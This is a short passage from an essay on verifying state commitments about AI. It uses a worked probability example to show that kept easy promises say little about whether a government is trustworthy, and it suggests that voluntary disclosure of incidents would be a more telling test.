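Almost none of these commitments is independently verified. The promises that outsiders can easily check are mostly about meetings and institutions. To check promises about dangerous conduct, outsiders have to rely on what a government or company reveals.

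Evidence that states kept these easy promises would also tell us little about whether they would keep harder ones. Suppose a trustworthy government keeps 95% of its easy promises, an untrustworthy one keeps 90%, and an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to be either. If the government keeps five easy promises in a row, the observer should raise the chance that it is trustworthy from 50% to only about 57%. If it breaks the first one, the chance should move further, falling to 33%.

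The leading AI powers have been willing to accept promises with no penalty and little verification, including in a year when AI models broke into real computer systems. Governments have hardly tried a deep agreement, so this short record does not show that unenforced AI agreements fail. Better evidence would come from a government doing something that hurt its own position. If the United States or China disclosed a failure that the other would not have discovered, the incident channel would have passed a test that no AI agreement between states has yet faced.
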